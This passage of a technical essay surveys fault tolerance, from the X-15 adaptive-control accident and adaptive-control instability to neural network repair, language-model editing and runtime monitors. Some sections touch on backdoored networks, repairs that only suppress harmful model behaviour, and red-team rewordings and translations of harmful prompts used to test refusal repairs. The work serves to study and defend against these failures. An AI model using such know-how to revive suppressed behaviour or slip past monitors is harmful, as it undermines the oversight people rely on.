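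On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading while ground control told Adams that it looked "real good". At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it at 10:34:30, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 adaptive control system began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at 26 degrees per second, their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams was killed.

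Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only fatal aerospace accident involving a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. It is less clear how much the MH-96 contributed. Barshi and colleagues attribute the accident mainly to the untested experiment and to the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn Adams. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it. But they conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, which he apparently forgot to do.

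Dydek and colleagues put more of the blame on the limits of adaptation. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, modeling the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spin and developed the oscillation. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault. This shows that such a fault would have been sufficient, but not that it occurred. They chose the 80% figure themselves, and their aircraft, unlike Adams's, never came out of the spin. One simulated fault is also far too little evidence for their claim that a modern design would have completed every X-15 flight safely.

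NASA (2015) reports that engineers knew about the X-15's oscillation before the accident but considered it harmless because they had assessed it only within its own subsystem, and that it became fatal in combination with other failures. A mathematical technique from the X-15's era was enough to explain it. NASA applied the lesson to its Space Launch System rocket, whose adaptive component only adjusts a conventional fixed-gain controller. It increases the controller's response when the rocket is far off its intended path and reduces it when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter that flew more than 100 trajectories imitating the rocket's.

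### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that laws like the one for roll were stable. Their proofs assumed that the engineer knew the structure of the controlled system, even if not its exact numbers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how much depended on that assumption. Their main example was this system:

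y = [2 / (s + 1)] × [229 / (s² + 30s + 229)] u

Here u is the control signal, y is the output and s stands for taking a rate of change. The first factor describes a simple system that responds over about a second. The second adds a lag of roughly 0.13 seconds, which the controller's designer has left out of the model. Every real system has some fast behaviour of this kind that its model omits.

The controller is u = k_r r + k_y y. For the simplified system, the ideal gains are k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1. Rohrs and colleagues started the gains near these values, held the command r constant at 2, and added a small sine wave to the measured output y, like one that electrical hum or a vibrating sensor might cause. The output appeared to settle, with a slight ripple, but k_y kept drifting downwards. After several minutes of simulated time, the system suddenly became unstable.

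The standard stability test shows that the full system becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17. The simplified system is stable for every negative k_y, so a designer who based calculations on it would not find this limit.

The drift occurs because the disturbance enters the update law twice. It is part of the measured output and also part of the error, and the law multiplies the two together. If the ripple in the output has size c, the ripple in the error has size a, and φ is the shift in timing between them, then their product has an average of

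½ a c cos φ.

This average is usually not zero, and the law keeps adding it to the gain. Both a and c are proportional to the disturbance, so halving the disturbance slows the drift to a quarter of its speed but does not stop it. Rohrs and colleagues found the same relationship in their simulations, where the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that reached the output. Under a constant command, sine waves caused drift at every frequency they tried. Even a constant disturbance eventually made the system unstable.

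The output shows little sign of trouble beforehand because many pairs of gains produce the same result. With a constant command, the output settles at the right value whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5, which is true of the ideal gains but also of 11.5 and −11. Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, describes the gains as drifting along such a line. If the command varies enough, only one point on the line gives the right output, so the gains tend to stay there. Åström advised "don't fit a model to bad data", meaning that the controller should check whether its signals contain enough information and stop adapting when they do not.

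Rohrs and colleagues also found that a command can cause instability without any disturbance. At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the real system lags half a cycle behind its input, so each correction makes the error worse. A command at that frequency made the system unstable, while one at half the frequency did not. Engineers can avoid such commands, although they can't control which disturbances occur.

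In an earlier report, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that a physical system under any of these algorithms would eventually become unstable. The 1985 paper limits the criticism to the algorithms as published, since varied commands might prevent some of the failures. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) nevertheless called the slow instability a new phenomenon, absent from feedback systems with fixed parameters. The repair process itself causes it. The controller in the example started with nearly correct gains and would have coped with the ripple indefinitely if they had stayed fixed.

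### Limits on adaptation

One remedy is a dead zone, which turns adaptation off when the error is small:

dk/dt = γ w e if |e| > e₀, and dk/dt = 0 otherwise.

Here k is any of the gains, w is the signal it multiplies, and e₀ is the largest error that ordinary disturbances should produce. The controller then ignores the ripple and responds only to larger errors, such as those from a damaged aileron. In effect, the dead zone is a monitor that triggers repairs, with e₀ as its alarm threshold. If e₀ is too high, the controller never corrects faults with small effects, and if it is too low, the drift resumes.

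Sigma-modification, which Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic proposed, limits how far the gains can go. It adds a leak:

dk/dt = γ w e − σ k,

where σ is a small positive number. The further the gain moves from zero, the harder the leak pulls it back. Suppose a disturbance pushes k_y down by 0.03 per second and σ is 0.01. If the push stays constant, the gain settles where the two effects balance, at −3, which is far from the limit of −17. The engineer does not need to know the size of the disturbance in advance, although a large enough one could still push the gain too far.

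The leak also shrinks correct gains. When the error is zero, they decay towards zero, losing about 1% of their value per second in this example, until the error returns and the controller has to adapt again. Engineers can reduce this problem by replacing σk with σ(k − k₀), where k₀ is a gain they have already tested. The gain then tends to drift back towards k₀ instead of zero.

Both remedies allow some permanent error in exchange for stability. Rohrs and colleagues also recommended "safety nets", such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. The later Simplex architecture is based on this idea.

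### Passive and active fault tolerance

Engineers can also prepare a system for faults without making it adapt continuously. *Fault-tolerant Control System Design and Analysis* (Jiang, 2003) distinguishes passive from active fault-tolerant control. A passive system has one fixed controller, which engineers design to work both in normal operation and under a list of expected faults. An active system detects and diagnoses a fault during operation, then reconfigures the controller.

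The system from the counterexample illustrates the passive approach. Suppose a fault halves the effect of every control movement. With fixed gains of 1.5 and −1, the output falls to 75% of the command. With gains of 5.5 and −5, it falls only to 92%, because stronger feedback corrects more of the loss. The controller does not have to detect the fault, so there is no delay and no risk of a wrong diagnosis. But the higher gains also amplify measurement noise and bring the healthy system closer to instability. The aircraft has these drawbacks on every flight, though the fault may never occur. A fault that the engineers did not plan for may still defeat the controller altogether.

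An active system can use the best gains for the healthy aircraft and switch to different ones after it diagnoses a fault, but the diagnosis takes time. If a fault makes an aircraft unstable, so that any deviation doubles every half second, a one-degree deviation grows to 16 degrees during a two-second diagnosis. Correcting it may then require more movement than the control surfaces can provide, even if the new gains are right. Engineers can speed up the diagnosis by lowering the threshold or using less data, but this produces more wrong diagnoses.

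A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. If the left aileron jams and the system shuts down the right one, the aircraft has lost both. After a false alarm, the system replaces a good controller with one designed for damage that isn't there. Passive tolerance therefore suits faults that are few, predictable and fast-acting, while active tolerance is more useful when faults vary too much for a single controller to handle.

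### Recovery blocks

Software engineers developed a form of active fault tolerance that needs no diagnosis, called recovery blocks. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, described them in 1975. He meant them to cope with design mistakes that remain in software after testing, whereas most fault-tolerant computers of the time guarded against broken hardware (Randell 1978, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of the 1975 work).

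*Backward error recovery* gives the basic structure as "ensure T by P else by Q else error". T is an acceptance test, P is the primary program and Q is an alternate that does the same job in another way. The computer saves the original value of any outside variable that the block changes, then runs P and applies T to the result. If the result passes, the program moves on. If it fails, or if P crashes, the computer restores the saved values and runs Q. If no alternate passes the test, the block reports an error.

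Suppose the block has to sort a list of numbers. P might be a fast, complicated program and Q a slow, simple one. The test could check that each number is at least as large as the one before and that the sum is unchanged. This takes much less work than sorting and would catch most bugs. It would miss a bug that turned a 3 and a 7 into a 4 and a 6, if the list was still in order. Q also helps only if it works on the inputs on which P fails, and separately written programs do not always fail independently.

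The method leaves the bug in place, so P will fail again on the same input. But it can make repair safer. Engineers can install a corrected program as P and keep the old version as Q. If the correction causes a regression that the test detects, Q takes over.

Recovery blocks work only if the system can undo what P did. A computer can restore a list of numbers, but the X-15-3 could not return to its position before the spin. A flight controller has to continue from wherever the fault left the aircraft, so it needs a test that detects the fault while recovery is still possible. An acceptance test is also harder to write for a learned component such as the sign reader, which has no exact specification.

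### NASA's F-15 tests

In the 2000s NASA tested continuous adaptation again, with a neural network and much tighter limits. The test aircraft was the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter with canards, which are small surfaces in front of the wings. A conventional controller used a fixed model of the healthy aircraft, and the network added corrections based on the difference between the aircraft's response and the desired one. The network did not diagnose faults or receive information about their cause.

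NASA's John Bosworth describes a simplified version of the network. For pitch it had just seven inputs, including the pilot's commands, the error and the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air, and it multiplied each by an adjustable weight. The update law on Bosworth's slides was

dW/dt = −G (U_err B + L |U_err| W),

where W is a weight, B is the input it multiplies, U_err is the error signal, G is the speed of adaptation and L is the strength of a leak. Unlike the leak in sigma-modification, this one is proportional to the size of the error, so the weights keep their values when there is no error. The network also had dead zones on the signals used for updates, and fixed limits on the weights.

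The engineers simulated two kinds of failure in flight. In one, they changed how strongly the canards reacted to the angle of the oncoming air, which made the aircraft less stable. In the other, they froze one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then had half its normal effect and also made the aircraft roll. Pilots flew in formation and tracked other aircraft, with and without adaptation, and rated the handling.

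Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that, with the stabilator frozen, adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but pilots tended to get into oscillations in roll. In these oscillations, a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging. Pilots also adapt to a damaged aircraft, which is probably harder when the controller is changing at the same time.

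Adaptation was more successful with the canard failure, where it made the aircraft more stable and brought its response closer to the reference model. But the weights kept changing as long as the pilot was manoeuvring, so a measurement of the aircraft's stability might no longer be accurate a few turns later.

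## How is a faulty learned component repaired, and how do repairs fail?

Adaptive controllers repair themselves while people depend on them. Engineers can avoid some of the problems this causes by repairing a component offline and testing the new version before anyone uses it. But they still have to change parameters that affect many behaviours, and they usually have only a few examples of the fault.

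### The repair problem

Suppose a network with parameters θ gives the output f(x; θ) for an input x, and engineers have a list of inputs that it gets wrong. With the two aims of repair as conditions, they look for the smallest change δ to the parameters:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to

f(x; θ + δ) = y for every listed input x with correct answer y, and

f(x; θ + δ) = f(x; θ) for every input unrelated to the fault.

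Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The last condition, locality, can't be checked in full because there are practically unlimited unrelated inputs and no exact rule for deciding which inputs are unrelated. Repair methods use an easier condition instead, such as requiring the network to stay correct on a sample of inputs it already gets right. Many also assume that small changes to the parameters will have small effects.

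Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, use a looser version. The repaired network f′ has to satisfy

V(f′) ≤ τ and accuracy(f′) ≥ accuracy(f) − ε,

where V measures how often the fault occurs, τ is the highest acceptable rate and ε is the accuracy that engineers are willing to lose. This is more realistic for large networks, where a perfect repair may not exist. However, it limits only the total damage. A repair that fixes 100 ordinary inputs and breaks 100 others leaves accuracy unchanged.

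### An example with two weights

The last layer of a classifier often multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose such a layer takes two features and has the weights (1, −1), and a positive score means "yes". The input (1, 2) scores 1 − 2 = −1, but it should score at least 1.

If the size of a repair is the total amount the weights change, the smallest repair raises the second weight by 1, giving (1, 0). The faulty input now scores 1. The score of the input (3, 1), which the layer had correctly accepted, rises from 2 to 3.

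But the input (1, 4), which used to score −3, correctly, now scores 1. Nobody notices this regression because nobody listed that input. The repaired layer ignores the second feature and outputs "yes" whenever the first is positive.

Engineers who find the regression can add a requirement that (1, 4) score −1 or less. The smallest repair then changes the weights to (3, −1), which gets all three inputs right. It also changes the score of (2, 5) from −3 to 1. That change may be another regression, or it may correct another case of the original fault. Engineers can't tell which from the weights alone, because they need to know the correct answer for (2, 5).

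### Retraining on the failures

The simplest repair is to train the network further on the inputs it got wrong. In the example, each training step on (1, 2) moves the weights in the direction (1, 2), so training until the score reaches 1 gives the weights (1.4, −0.2). The input (1, 4) then scores 0.6, which is still a regression. Engineers therefore mix in examples the network already gets right.

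Fang and colleagues point out that when there are only a few failures to learn from, the network may underfit, because the original data outweighs the failures, and the fault remains. It may also overfit by learning irrelevant details of the failures. For example, if all the photographs of misread signs at dusk came from one street, the sign reader might learn to recognise the street.

Several methods try to use the available failures to obtain more images for retraining. According to You and colleagues, DeepRepair learns the visual style of the failing images and applies it to ordinary training images. HUDD groups the failures by heat maps of the network's internal activity, picks representative cases from each group, and retrains on similar images from a separate set. For the sign reader, DeepRepair might make thousands of daytime photographs look as if they were taken at dusk, but the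 network would then learn any errors in the simulated dusk.

### Locating parameters and solving for new values

Other methods look for the parameters responsible, so that they can leave the rest alone. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, score each connection into a suspicious neuron by how much more signal it carries when the network fails:

score = average of |n × w| over failing inputs − average of |n × w| over passing inputs,

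where w is the connection's weight and n is the value it receives.

With (3, 1) as the only passing input, this gives the two-weight layer's first weight a score of 1 − 3 = −2 and its second a score of 2 − 1 = 1. The second weight therefore looks responsible, but changing it leads to the bad repair (1, 0). Adding (1, 4) to the passing inputs changes the scores to −1 and −0.5, so the second weight still ranks higher. Yet changing the second weight alone cannot fix (1, 2) and keep (1, 4) negative, while raising the first weight to 3 does both. A weight that carries much of the faulty signal can therefore be the wrong one to change.

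Sun and colleagues locate a fault by estimating how much each layer and neuron contributes to the wrong output, then search for new weights with an evolutionary algorithm. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted through the training data. There they compare the faulty network with a clean one, which engineers may not have. Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProv*, leave the weights unchanged and alter or switch off the outputs of suspicious neurons. They call this repair, which is reasonable because the change is a fixed part of the network and no detector triggers it.

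Once engineers have chosen which weights to change, they can calculate new values instead of searching for them. NNrepair adds an unknown amount to each suspicious weight, then runs the network on passing and failing inputs to express its neurons' values as formulas in those unknowns. A solver looks for amounts that correct the failures and preserve the passing cases. In a small example, Usman and colleagues repair a network that puts the input (1.5, 2) in the wrong class. One of its inner neurons is on for this input but off for correctly classified inputs of the same class. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches the neuron off and corrects the answer without changing the answers for the four passing inputs.

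NNrepair improved the accuracy of classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs by up to 45.56 percentage points on images containing an attacker's trigger, but by only 0.20 points on ordinary images. The failures on images with the trigger all have the same cause, which probably makes them much easier to repair together.

Solvers can also prove that a repair holds throughout a region of inputs. This is easy for the two-weight layer. If the weights are (3, −1), the first feature is between 0 and 1, and the second is between 4 and 5, the score is highest at (1, 4), where it is −1, so the layer answers "no" throughout this region. A deep network has far more complicated boundaries. Sun and colleagues note that provable methods struggle with large networks and may work only with particular types of neuron. A method based on constraint solving ran out of memory when You and colleagues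 tried it on a 249-layer network.

### Adding a patch network

A patch network can correct one region of inputs without touching the original weights. Li and colleagues build theirs for networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and computes a simple linear function in each. If N inequalities of the form a·x ≤ b describe the region around a faulty input, a small "support network" can compute

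s(x) = ReLU( n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N − N + 1 ).

Each term n is 1 if x satisfies the corresponding inequality and falls to 0 as x moves a short distance past the boundary. So s(x) is 1 inside the region, where all N terms are 1, and 0 a little way outside it, where at least one term is 0. Linear programming then finds the smallest correction that gives the wanted answer throughout the region, and the support network confines the correction to that region.

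A strictly local patch prevents regressions but also stops the repair from generalising. In the two-weight example, such a patch could add 2 to the score of inputs near (1, 2) and leave (1, 4) at −3. It would also leave (2, 4) at −2, although that input has the same ratio between its features and may well have the same fault. Changing the weights to (3, −1) would have corrected it.

### Editing a language model

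Developers often want to correct a single fact in a language model, such as the name of a country's president. This is called model editing, and *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into four groups. Fine-tuning trains some of the weights on the new fact. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT identify parameters that seem to store the fact and change them. Meta-learning methods train a second network to predict the right change. Extension methods such as GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and add new parameters to hold the edits.

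Researchers usually test whether the edited model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is rephrased, and answers unrelated questions as it did before. A repair can pass all of these tests and still be bad.

### Overfitting to the reported cases

Yang and colleagues tested six model-editing methods on real questions that Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, had answered wrongly. They edited in the correct answers one at a time, starting each time from the original model. The methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

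Most of the difference came from the old tests, which gave the model part of the answer. They used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct words so far and has it predict only the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with a different first name, the test replaces that name with "Horacio" before the model predicts the surname. The old tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so they missed any errors after that point. On the new questions, GRACE scored 98.3% under the old procedure and 1.2% under the realistic one. ROME fell less, from 95.5% to 58.5%.

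*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found a different shortcut by testing edited models on negated questions. Suppose an edit teaches a model that a musician plays the piano. The model should not answer "piano" when asked which instrument the musician does not play. Edited models often gave the edited answer to such questions, which suggests that many edits attach an answer to certain words instead of teaching a fact.

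Repairs to image classifiers can also overfit. The repair method HUDD made networks easier to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to images on all five datasets that You and colleagues used. They suspect that the repair overfitted to the small number of failures.

The remedy is to test a repair on inputs that the repairers did not use, including ones where the new behaviour would be wrong. This would have exposed each of the failures above, but it depends on someone thinking of the right variations. A proof that covers a region of inputs is stronger, because it holds for every input in the region, including those nobody thought of. But engineers have to define the region mathematically, which they can do for small changes in the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, but not for all photographs of a 50 sign at dusk. A proof about small changes to one photograph therefore gives little evidence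 of how the component will handle a sign on another street.

### Regressions

You and colleagues compared 16 repair methods on five image datasets, using separate images for repair, for choosing the best version and for the final test. One test used 10,000 small photographs, some in colour and some not, of which the original network got about 3,450 wrong. Converted from percentages into approximate numbers of images, some of the results were:

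| Method | What it changes | Errors fixed | New errors | Accuracy (originally 65.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD | Whole network, retrained on images like the failures | 990 | 660 | 68.8% |
| Editable Training | Whole network, retrained with a new objective | 1,260 | 1,250 | 65.5% |
| Arachne | A few weights, found by search | 150 | 160 | 65.4% |
| I-REPAIR | Weights with most influence on the failures | 290 | 360 | 64.9% |
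| INNER | Neurons that contribute most to the failures | 460 | 960 | 60.5% |

Editable Training fixed more than a third of the errors but caused about as many new ones, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see almost no change. HUDD, the best method on this dataset, still caused two new errors for every three it fixed. Methods that made larger changes generally fixed more errors and caused more new ones. Across all the datasets, only 11 of 63 combinations of method and network fixed over 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy.

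The methods also did worse on larger networks. Apricot, which trains 20 extra networks to decide how to adjust the weights, fixed 74% of a small digit classifier's errors. On a 249-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, it cut accuracy by over 10%. None of the methods fixed more than 13% of that network's errors.

The standard way to check a repair for new faults is regression testing, in which engineers run the repaired component on inputs that the old one got right and look at every answer that changed. But a broad test can miss damage close to the repair. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied repairs that make language models refuse particular harmful requests. For each harmful prompt, they wrote ten harmless ones with a similar structure or some of the same words. In one case, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice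 exam, fell by 0.07 points, while its score for answering the harmless prompts fell by 26.3. These repairs change a model's internal values while it runs, not its weights, but the same test would work for either.

A regression test should therefore concentrate on inputs near the repair as well as on typical ones. It should also weigh mistakes by severity, because mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post is worse than mistaking a van for a lorry. In *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues obtained risk levels for different mistakes from partners in the car industry. Their method finds a separate repair for each critical type of mistake, then merges the repairs according to risk. On their driving images, it did better than retraining. A study by You and colleagues found that it fixed less than 5% of the errors on other datasets, though the study counted every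 error equally, while the method weighs errors by risk.

Engineers can also keep the old network and average its confidence scores with those of the repaired one. When You and colleagues tried this on a repaired face classifier, it reduced regressions and kept accuracy fairly high. But the system has to run both networks, and the average may bring the fault back where the old network is very confident in a wrong answer.

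### Side effects that build up over many edits

A deployed model usually needs many repairs, and each one starts from the state the earlier ones left. In Yang and colleagues' tests on real questions, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 consecutive edits. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) studies edits that teach programming models about changes to software libraries. After successive edits with ROME or MEMIT, models mostly failed to produce any working code, and one only repeated "def", the word that begins a function in Python. GRACE did best, although it had done worst in Yang and colleagues' tests. Keeping the original weights, as GRACE does, protects a model from accumulated damage but does not ensure that the edits are useful.

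Some of the damage comes from the order of training. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that editing researchers usually trained a model on one fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next and never went back. After they trained Llama-3-8B this way on 1,000 facts, divided into five groups, its success rate was 96% on the last group but 51% on the first. When they instead went through the whole set several times, as in ordinary training, every group reached at least 97%. With a few more adjustments, plain fine-tuning outperformed specialised editing methods. They report that it scaled to 100,000 edits, and to models of up to 72 billion parameters, without loss of general ability.

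This is good news for repair, since developers can often collect faults and fix them in batches. But tests of general ability can miss serious damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) examines how a model weighs documents against what it learned in training. After 1,000 edits by a cautious form of fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same MMLU score as before, 62.75%. But its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% on questions about facts that the edits had not touched, when each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one.

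The edited model's confidence had also become a worse guide to when it was right. Random changes of the same size to the same layers had almost no such effect, so the damage came from the specific edits and not just from disturbing the weights. MEMIT's damage was spread over the five layers it changed. Removing any one layer's edits undid only about half of the effect. The edits to any single layer did almost nothing on their own, so checking the repair one layer at a time would have missed the damage.

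Anand made the fine-tuning edits one at a time, a procedure that Yang and colleagues blame for earlier failures. Training on all the edits together might do less harm, but Yang and colleagues' tests of general ability did not cover this kind of judgement.

In three of the five combinations of model and method Anand tried, the MMLU score fell to about the level of guessing. The success rate of the edits stayed at 100% throughout, so a developer who tested only the edits would have missed the damage.

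Another remedy is to control the size and direction of each change. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that several of the most durable editors rescale the signals behind each edit in the same way:

z̃ = (z − m) / σ,

where z is one of the values used to calculate the change, and m and σ are its average and spread over all the edits so far. The editors also penalise large changes. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this limits the size of the updates and makes them nearly perpendicular to one another, so that a new edit interferes little with old ones. Two such editors remained stable over 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, and collapsed when the researchers removed the rescaling. Earlier edits even helped later ones, because they gave better estimates of m and σ.

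The proof assumes that the edits all come from the same distribution and that the averages drift more and more slowly. A long list of similar facts may satisfy these assumptions, but a mix of edits that fixes a few names one month, a coding habit the next and a safety problem after that probably would not. Results also vary between models. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) reports tests of a different way of controlling updates, with 15,000 edits to Llama-3-8B but only 5,000 to Qwen2.5-7B, because further edits made the Qwen model collapse under every method.

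### Suppression without removal

A repair can also suppress a behaviour without removing its cause. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes a symptom called "epistemic dissonance", in which an edited model outputs the new fact, then explicitly contradicts it and never returns to it. The old fact apparently survives the edit and reappears as the model generates more text. A test that checks only the first few words would count the edit as a success.

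Whether this matters depends on the reason for the repair. If the sign reader keeps some tendency to read 80 but always reports 50, drivers are no worse off. It matters much more when someone is trying to bring the behaviour back, as with dangerous instructions or private data. PRUNE, Li and colleagues' patch method, is for people who withdraw their data from a trained classifier. It makes the classifier give a wrong answer on each withdrawn item but leaves the weights that learned from the item in place. Li and colleagues warn that models can leak information about data supposedly removed from them, and they test PRUNE against attacks designed to infer which items were in the training data.

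Testers can look for suppressed behaviour by rewording requests, translating them or letting the model write at length. Canesse and colleagues generated 19 variants of every harmful prompt in their study, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Such tests can show that a behaviour remains, but they cannot prove that it is gone.

The most thorough remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the offending data. This is very expensive for a large model and may not visibly change its behavior. Li and colleagues point out that a retrained classifier often gives the same answers on the removed data as the original did, because it has learned the same patterns from similar examples. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to tell from the model's answers whether the owner retrained it.

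### Repairs that miss the cause

Improvement after a repair is weak evidence that the engineers have understood the fault. In *Repairing DNN Architecture*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with mistakes in network design and training settings, such as an unsuitable learning rate. They collected nine faulty networks from developers' online questions and created 21 more by planting mistakes. They then compared three established tools with a random baseline, which trained networks with random settings and kept the best. Each tool could use 10, 20 or 50 times the original training time.

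Across all three time limits, every tool could run in 52 cases. HEBO, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, found a statistically significant improvement in 36 of them. BOHB, a similar tool, did so in 35, random search in 33, and AutoTrainer, which looks for known symptoms and applies fixes from a list, in 27. With the middle time limit, random search and HEBO each closed a median of 55% of the gap between the faulty network and the correct one, compared with 45% for BOHB and 18% for AutoTrainer. None of the tools worked well on the larger and more complex networks.

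Random search and the two tools that resemble it typically changed 80% to 90% of the settings, far more than the developers' own fixes did. For the real faults, these changes nearly always included the types of change that the developers had made, along with many others. Such a repair may work well, but developers cannot tell from it what was wrong, so they may make the same mistake in the next network. They can identify the fault by undoing the changes one at a time and keeping only those that matter, but each attempt requires training the network again.

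Locating a fault in particular weights has a similar weakness. In a study of fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B the same 1,000 facts by training it in 160 different places, one at a time, and nearly all of them worked. A successful edit in one layer is therefore no evidence that the model stored the fact there. The choice of place did affect how well the model handled rephrased questions and how much general ability it kept, so localisation seems more useful for limiting side effects than for diagnosis.

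A better test of a diagnosis is whether it predicts failures that nobody has seen yet. Engineers who think that low orange light makes the sign reader fail can take photographs it reads correctly, change only the colour and brightness of the light, and check whether it starts to read 80. If it does, they can repeat the test after the repair with photographs of other signs. If changing the light doesn't cause misreadings, the real cause may be something else common at dusk, such as glare on the windscreen or blur from a longer exposure. Retraining on the reported photographs might still fix those cases, but the sign reader would keep failing whenever the glare or blur returned.

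## How does a runtime monitor catch and compensate for a fault, and how does it fail?

A monitor can respond to a misread sign whether the cause was orange light, glare or blur, as long as the error produces a detectable symptom. Designers have to choose that symptom, decide how strong it must be to raise an alarm, and make sure the response is safe.

### What a monitor can watch

A monitor on the inputs checks whether the component is working in suitable conditions. For the sign reader, it might measure the colour and brightness of each image. Like Minsky's censors that act on precursors, it can raise an alarm early, but it can't determine whether the network's answer would have been right.

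A monitor can also watch the network's activations, the internal values it computes between input and output. Activations may show that two answers were nearly tied, or that a language model is processing a dangerous request phrased in harmless words. The designers need access to the network's internals, though, and retraining the network may change what the values mean.

The simplest approach is often for the monitor to check the system's outputs. A speed limit of 83 is impossible, and a limit of 80 outside a school is unlikely. But a wrong output may be plausible, like a reading of 80 on a country road where the limit is 50.

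Finally, a monitor can watch the system's effects on the world, such as the car moving much faster than the traffic around it. This can reveal faults anywhere in the system, including ones nobody anticipated, but only after they have begun to affect the car.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, combines several of these. Its system, from NASA and Boeing, steers a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading error. The monitor can receive the network's outputs, confidence and internal values, and independent data, such as readings from redundant sensors. One rule limits the distance the network may report. Another raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for about ten seconds, so brief glitches, which the steering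 corrects anyway, do not trigger it. After an alarm, the system can estimate the aircraft's position from its earlier speed and direction, or stop and contact a remote operator.

He et al. used simulated runs to study where to set an alarm threshold. When they required the aircraft to stay within 30 feet of the centre line, almost no runs succeeded. At 40 feet about half did, and at 50 feet all did. A monitor set to 30 feet would therefore interrupt nearly every run, while a very loose limit might let the aircraft leave the runway.

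### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks tend to make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, and often remain confident while making them. Some monitors therefore score how familiar each input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, mention two common scores. A classifier produces a raw score z for each possible answer, and the usual formula for its confidence in answer i is

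p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j).

The simpler detector raises an alarm when the largest p is low. The other uses a quantity called energy:

E = −log Σ exp(z_j).

Suppose there are two possible answers. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88%, and so do 12 and 10, because confidence depends only on the difference between the scores. The energies differ, at about −2.1 for the first pair and −12.1 for the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger raw scores, so the higher energy of the first pair can indicate that the evidence was weak.

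Designers can set the threshold by running the detector on normal images that they did not use for training. If they have 10,000 such images and accept a false-alarm rate of 1%, they set the threshold so that the 100 least familiar images fall beyond it. This requires no examples of faults, so designers can do it without knowing what the faults will be. But it controls only the false-alarm rate. The share of failing inputs the detector catches depends on how unusual those inputs look, and the false-alarm rate stays near 1% only while normal inputs resemble the 10,000 images. If those images were all taken in summer, the first snow might cause many false alarms.

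Unfamiliar inputs are also not always dangerous. A sign with snow along its top edge may be unusual and perfectly legible, while the 50 sign at dusk may look ordinary to the detector. Vardal and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to predict how accurate a sign reader would be. They took photographs of German road signs and added blur and haze. The formula for haze was

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where x is a pixel, C is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength, from 0 to 1. Each combination of haze and blur produced a separate set of images. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each set, labelled the images accordingly, and trained a second network to predict the label from the image.

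In their example, the car drives normally if the predicted accuracy is above 70%, limits its top speed between 40% and 70%, and stops or hands over control below 40%. These graded responses are less disruptive than an emergency stop at every alarm. The thresholds seem too lenient for a real car, since a sign reader with 71% accuracy would misread 29 signs in 100 without triggering any response. The monitor assesses the conditions rather than each reading, so it can't identify which readings are wrong.

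### The Simplex architecture

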